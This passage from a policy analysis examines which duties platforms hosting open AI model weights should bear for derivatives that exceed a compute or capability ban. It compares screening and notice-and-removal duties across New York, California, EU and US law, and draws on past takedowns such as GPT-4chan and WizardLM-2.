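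The reply has limits too. The Future of Life Institute defends liability for developers partly by arguing that only they have access to a model's design, data and test results. This argument is strong when the model is closed, but once the weights are public, B can test the finished derivative directly, and only B knows what it added. A's advantage is that it acts first, when one decision can prevent thousands of later ones. A loses that advantage when the danger comes from a very large training run, an unforeseen merge or another company's teacher model.

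Strict liability would also affect open and closed developers differently. LawAI's commentary argues that strict liability simply makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which is fair when they also collect most of the benefits. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover the risk, but one that gives its weights away can't charge the hospitals and universities that use them, so it may hold back a model that would have done far more good than harm.

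For small developers, the opposite can happen. If A believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected cost is $100,000, about a fifth of what it spent on chips. A large company would take that seriously, but a start-up with $2 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200. Compulsory insurance could make the start-up bear more of the risk, but an insurer would have to estimate how dangerous unknown derivatives might become, and would probably want to see the same fine-tuning tests.

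## Duties of the platforms that host model weights

If B is anonymous or refuses to delete its upload, only platform C can stop people from downloading the file there, since fining B or suing A doesn't take it offline. C didn't train the model, so the case for giving it duties depends on what it can find out and how quickly it can act.

### What a platform can see

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository with its full version history. According to Hugging Face's documentation, publishers can add a description and other metadata, and build small apps that let visitors try a model in the browser. A platform like this knows which account uploaded a file, when, and what the publisher wrote about it. It also counts downloads, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses those public counts to study which models people build on. The platform has no access to the publisher's training logs and can't tell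 what people do with a copy on their own computers. If it also runs the model on its own servers, it may learn much more from the prompts and answers.

Hugging Face's storage system splits large files into chunks and looks for the unique ones. This should make exact copies easy to find, but it won't reveal most derivatives, because full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight and quantising rewrites the whole file.

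Hugging Face is by far the best-documented host. It had 13 million users and more than 500,000 public datasets in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). By autumn 2026 it had more than 3 million public models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* calls it the primary global platform for open weights since 2019 and counts 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope also host models, and Civitai specialises in image models.

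### Screening, notice or no duty

A law could make C check every upload, make it remove a file after someone reports it, or leave it alone.

| Duty | What C must know | Cost to C | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before upload | The model's total compute or its test results | High, unless most uploads are exempt | False declarations, hidden base models, most distillation |
| Removal after notice | Which file is forbidden, and who decided that | Low | Models nobody reports, and copies people made before the notice |
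| No duty | Nothing | None | Every forbidden file whose publisher won't remove it |

Hugging Face already scans uploads for malware, so automated screening is possible in principle. But malware scanners detect known patterns, and a weights file contains no record of the compute used to produce it. C would have to rely on B's declaration, compare the weights with those of known models, or test what the model can do.

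The number of public models on Hugging Face grew by about a million between 2025 and autumn 2026, or roughly 3,000 a day. Running a $500 capability test on each would cost $1.5 million a day. Comparing weights is much cheaper. Bin Adil and Aamir's lineage tool takes two minutes per model, so checking every new model would take about 100 machine-hours a day. But a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of uploads would hold up about 30 honest publishers a day.

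If C screened only the 2 per cent or so of uploads large enough to matter for a compute ban, it would have 60 a day to check, and testing them all would cost $30,000 a day. Screening only large uploads would be risky under a capability ban, because a small model can be good at hacking.

C could also wait to test a model until it reached 200 downloads. More than 85 per cent of models on Hugging Face have fewer, so this would avoid most of the work. But by the time C tested a model, there could be up to 200 copies that it couldn't recall.

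Removing models after notice takes a platform much less work than finding them itself. The main risk is a mistaken or malicious notice. Ko claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar model from a Chinese one, then withdrew the accusation two days later. A platform that had to remove a model after every complaint would have taken down a legitimate one in the meantime. A private complaint should therefore lead to a review, and only a regulator's order should require removal.

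### New York's exclusion of hosts

New York's amended RAISE Act puts no duty on a platform that only hosts models developed by others. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use, deploy, license or host such models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a frontier model.

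The exclusion depends on the word "only". A company that trains a frontier model and also runs a hosting site has duties for its own model but none for its customers' uploads. The exclusion makes sense in a law about safety frameworks and incident reports, because C has little to report about a model it didn't make. Under a release ban, it would leave B's file online whenever the regulator couldn't find B.

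### Hosting as distribution

The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill takes the opposite approach. It defines a "distributor" as anyone, other than a developer or deployer, who makes a frontier model or a derivative of one available to others in the course of business, and it lists hosting as the first example. This definition would probably cover a commercial platform even though its downloads are free, but not a hobbyist who shared a copy with friends.

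Under the bill, a "deployer" includes anyone who "makes available" a frontier model, and a distributor can't also be a deployer. C therefore seems to be a deployer when it hosts a frontier model and a distributor when it hosts a derivative that isn't one. The difference hardly matters, because the bill makes developers, distributors and deployers liable on the same terms.

C would be liable only if the model was defective and C's acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold C responsible. C could argue that it only stored a file. Victims would reply that the attacker got the file from C and C left it up after a warning. The bill excludes a party only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could find it a proximate cause.

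Liability is joint and several, as in the ARCH Act, so C could have to cover A's and B's shares if they couldn't pay. But the bill makes each party liable "to the extent" that it caused the harm, and a court could read those words as limiting C to its own share.

When dividing the loss, a court would consider how much each party knew about the model's risks and how close its actions were to the harm. This favours a platform that knew little. But the bill lets a court find a model defective because someone in the chain "should have known" of a risk and gave no adequate warning. A platform's lawyers would probably advise it to screen uploads or refuse large models. Removing a model promptly wouldn't guarantee protection, since complying with another regulation doesn't by itself defeat a claim.

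C could require uploaders to promise to cover its losses, because the bill cancels such promises only when they protect a frontier developer. C could not collect on a promise from an anonymous account, so it might accept large models only from companies it had identified.

The bill is a poor substitute for a removal duty because it applies only after someone has suffered harm. It could also make C liable for hosting A's base model, even though that model is below the threshold and the ban allows it.

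### California's hosting rule

California already has a law that forbids platforms to host certain models, although its purpose is to label AI-made media. From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids a hosting platform to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the required machine-readable marks, which identify the system that made an image, video or audio clip.

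The rule doesn't affect B's text model. If B had instead fine-tuned an image generator and removed the marking, C would have to stop offering the file once it knew about the removal. The rule is close to what a release ban needs because it applies to the file, whether or not anyone can identify the person who changed it.

AB 853 covers any website or app that offers a system's source code or weights for download by a California resident, whether free or paid. The bill sets no minimum size, so it covers a university's mirror site as well as Hugging Face. It carelessly defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform", though a court would almost certainly treat the two as the same.

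The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but hosts aren't on that list. A social media site that broke the law for 100 days could owe $500,000, while a host that left one forbidden model up for the same time might owe only $5,000. A prosecutor could try to count each download as a violation, but the bill doesn't mention downloads.

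A later bill, SB 1000, widened the disclosure duty, which had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Since September 30, 2026, it has covered any system publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). If the hosting rule applies as written in AB 853, platforms will also have to remove little-known image models when they learn that the marks are missing.

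SB 1000 sets deadlines that apply when a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the provider's system so that it no longer complies. The provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee who receives notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop both using it and making it available, including any copies or modified versions. If the licensee doesn't report having done either, the provider must tell the attorney general. The steps Morrison Foerster lists don't include telling the platform that hosts the file, so the platform may have to learn of the change some other way.

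Providers don't have to look for altered copies. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, already described the process as covering only identifiable licensees, with no duty to monitor them. An anonymous B would therefore escape the process, and C would have no legal reason to investigate. AB 853 gives platforms an incentive to avoid finding out, just as a knowledge rule does for publishers.

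Most of the public argument was about licences. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group, wanted providers to revoke the licences of people who remove disclosures, because AB 853's platform duties don't apply to a licensee who alters the system. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open source licences are meant to be irrevocable. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how free software licences work and that these AI systems aren't free software. The enacted law lets the provider send a notice instead of revoking the licence.

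A release ban avoids this dispute because it makes distributing the file unlawful whatever the licence permits. C can then remove B's model without A revoking the licence.

### European notice rules and American immunity

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for a user's file as long as the host doesn't know the file is illegal, or acts quickly once it does. Hosts must let anyone report illegal content, and a report should explain the problem and give the file's exact location. A report counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

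A stranger's report that B's model took 1.04e24 FLOP would seldom be enough, because C would have to check A's token count and B's training logs, and decide which runs count under the law. An order from a regulator that had already done this work would be enough. The act also forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor what users store, so a national law requiring platforms to screen every upload would probably conflict with it.

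In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws, but not federal criminal law. B's weights seem to be information that B provided, so C would have a strong defence against a claim for hosting them. C could use the same defence against the Institute's bill if a state adopted it, and perhaps against AB 853.

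Victims could argue that they are suing C as the distributor of a defective product rather than as a publisher. Courts have allowed some claims about a platform's own design, but it is uncertain how they would treat a weights file. C's defence would be weaker if it ran B's model for visitors, because its own servers would then produce the harmful answers. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a removal duty into a federal ban and stating that Section 230 doesn't block that duty.

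### What happened after earlier removals

The best-known removals had nothing to do with compute thresholds, but they show what happens to the copies.

In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan within days of its release because it produced abusive text. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had created it by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from an extremist message board. Copies of GPT-4chan kept circulating on other sites. GPT-J stayed online, and A's base model should too.

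In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it, explaining that they had missed a required toxicity test. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back on Hugging Face. The open licence allowed this, so the platform had no obvious reason to remove the new copies, as it would have had under a release ban.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Within weeks, users had moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face. Removing a model from one platform can therefore have little effect unless other platforms learn about the removal and follow the same rule.

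Peer-to-peer sharing is even harder to stop. Each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no single company stores the file or can take it down. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone shared the weights this way. Meta got some copies removed from ordinary websites, but the files remained easy to find.

B's model would be easy to share in the same way. With 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it takes up 40 gigabytes, which would download in under an hour over a 100-megabit connection. A 4-bit quantised copy takes up about 10 gigabytes.

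Removing the model from C still helps, because software can no longer fetch it from there automatically and most people won't search for another copy. Removal also makes others less likely to build on the model. But a skilled attacker will probably find a copy anyway, so removal gives the least protection against the people a capability ban is mainly meant to stop.

Speed therefore matters a great deal. If 50 people an hour download B's model, there will be 1,200 copies after a day and 8,400 after a week, the combined length of California's two notice periods. Nobody can undo those downloads, while a mistaken suspension does harm only until the file is restored, so a regulator that suspects serious danger should be able to make C suspend downloads within hours and decide about permanent removal later.

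### What C should do about B's model

Suppose a regulator tells C that B's model is over the threshold and proves that it descends from A's. C then has to decide what to do about the related files. The table uses the rule that counts each training run once, and treats an adapter as part of the model its publisher trained it for.

| File on C's platform | Under a compute ban | Under a capability ban |
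|---|---|---|
| B's model, with its exact and quantised copies | Remove | Remove |
| An earlier version B saved after adding 1.5e23 FLOP | Keep, since the total is 9.9e23 | Test |
| B's changes as an adapter or a file of differences | Remove | Remove |
| Someone else's adapter for B's model | Remove | Test with B's model |
| An adapter for A's model | Keep if the total with A's training is below 1e24 | Keep unless there is separate evidence of danger |
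| A merge of B's model with another derivative of A's | Remove | Test the merge |
| A student trained on B's model's answers | Keep if its own total is below 1e24 | Test |
| A's base model | Keep | Keep, but retest if B's training was cheap |

C has to check the version history as well as the current files, because people may still be able to download the forbidden model after B replaces it with a lawful one. The history may also include versions B saved during the first four fifths of its training run, before it crossed the threshold. Those are lawful under a compute ban, so C has no reason to delete them.

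After the platform removes B's model, people who already have a copy can still use an adapter that someone else made for it. Leaving the adapter online would therefore let them keep improving a forbidden model, though the adapter may look harmless on its own.

The merged model is over the threshold because it contains both A's training and B's, unless the law exempts parents that contribute a very small share. Automatically removing the distilled student model would make little sense under either ban, because the student contains none of B's weights.

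A hosting platform can find declared derivatives through their base-model tags, but many derivatives have no tag. The platform should have to remove the files the regulator names and any declared derivatives that clearly cross the threshold, and refer doubtful cases to the regulator. Requiring it to find every undeclared derivative would turn a notice rule that is easy to follow into a duty to screen all the models it hosts.

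C should also keep a private copy of B's file and its upload records, because the regulator needs the evidence and B may appeal. If B shows that A overstated its token count, C can restore the model. In the meantime, C could send other platforms a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents. Platforms can use it to find only identical copies, because changing a single weight changes the code.

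### Overblocking, concentration and foreign hosts

A platform that faces penalties for leaving a model up but none for removing it will tend to remove too much. C might delete every derivative of A's model rather than work out which ones contain B's training. A narrow duty reduces this risk, because if C can avoid penalties by following the regulator's orders on time, it gains little by removing anything else. Publishers should also receive a reason for any removal and a quick appeal, and the regulator should have to justify any suspension by a deadline.

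Concentration is a greater danger. A costly duty would strengthen Hugging Face's position, because a small archive can't spend $30,000 a day on tests. Governments would also come to rely on one company's decisions about what researchers can download. Limiting screening to the biggest platforms would protect small ones, but B could then easily use a small one instead. A duty to obey removal orders is cheap enough to apply to every platform, and a public list of those orders would let outsiders check how governments and platforms use the power to remove models.

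Neither reform helps much when B uploads the file to a site in a state that hasn't adopted the ban. A member state could threaten the foreign company that runs the site if the company has offices or customers in the member state. It could also order internet providers to block the site, but that would block every lawful model on it too, and anyone with a VPN could still download B's model.
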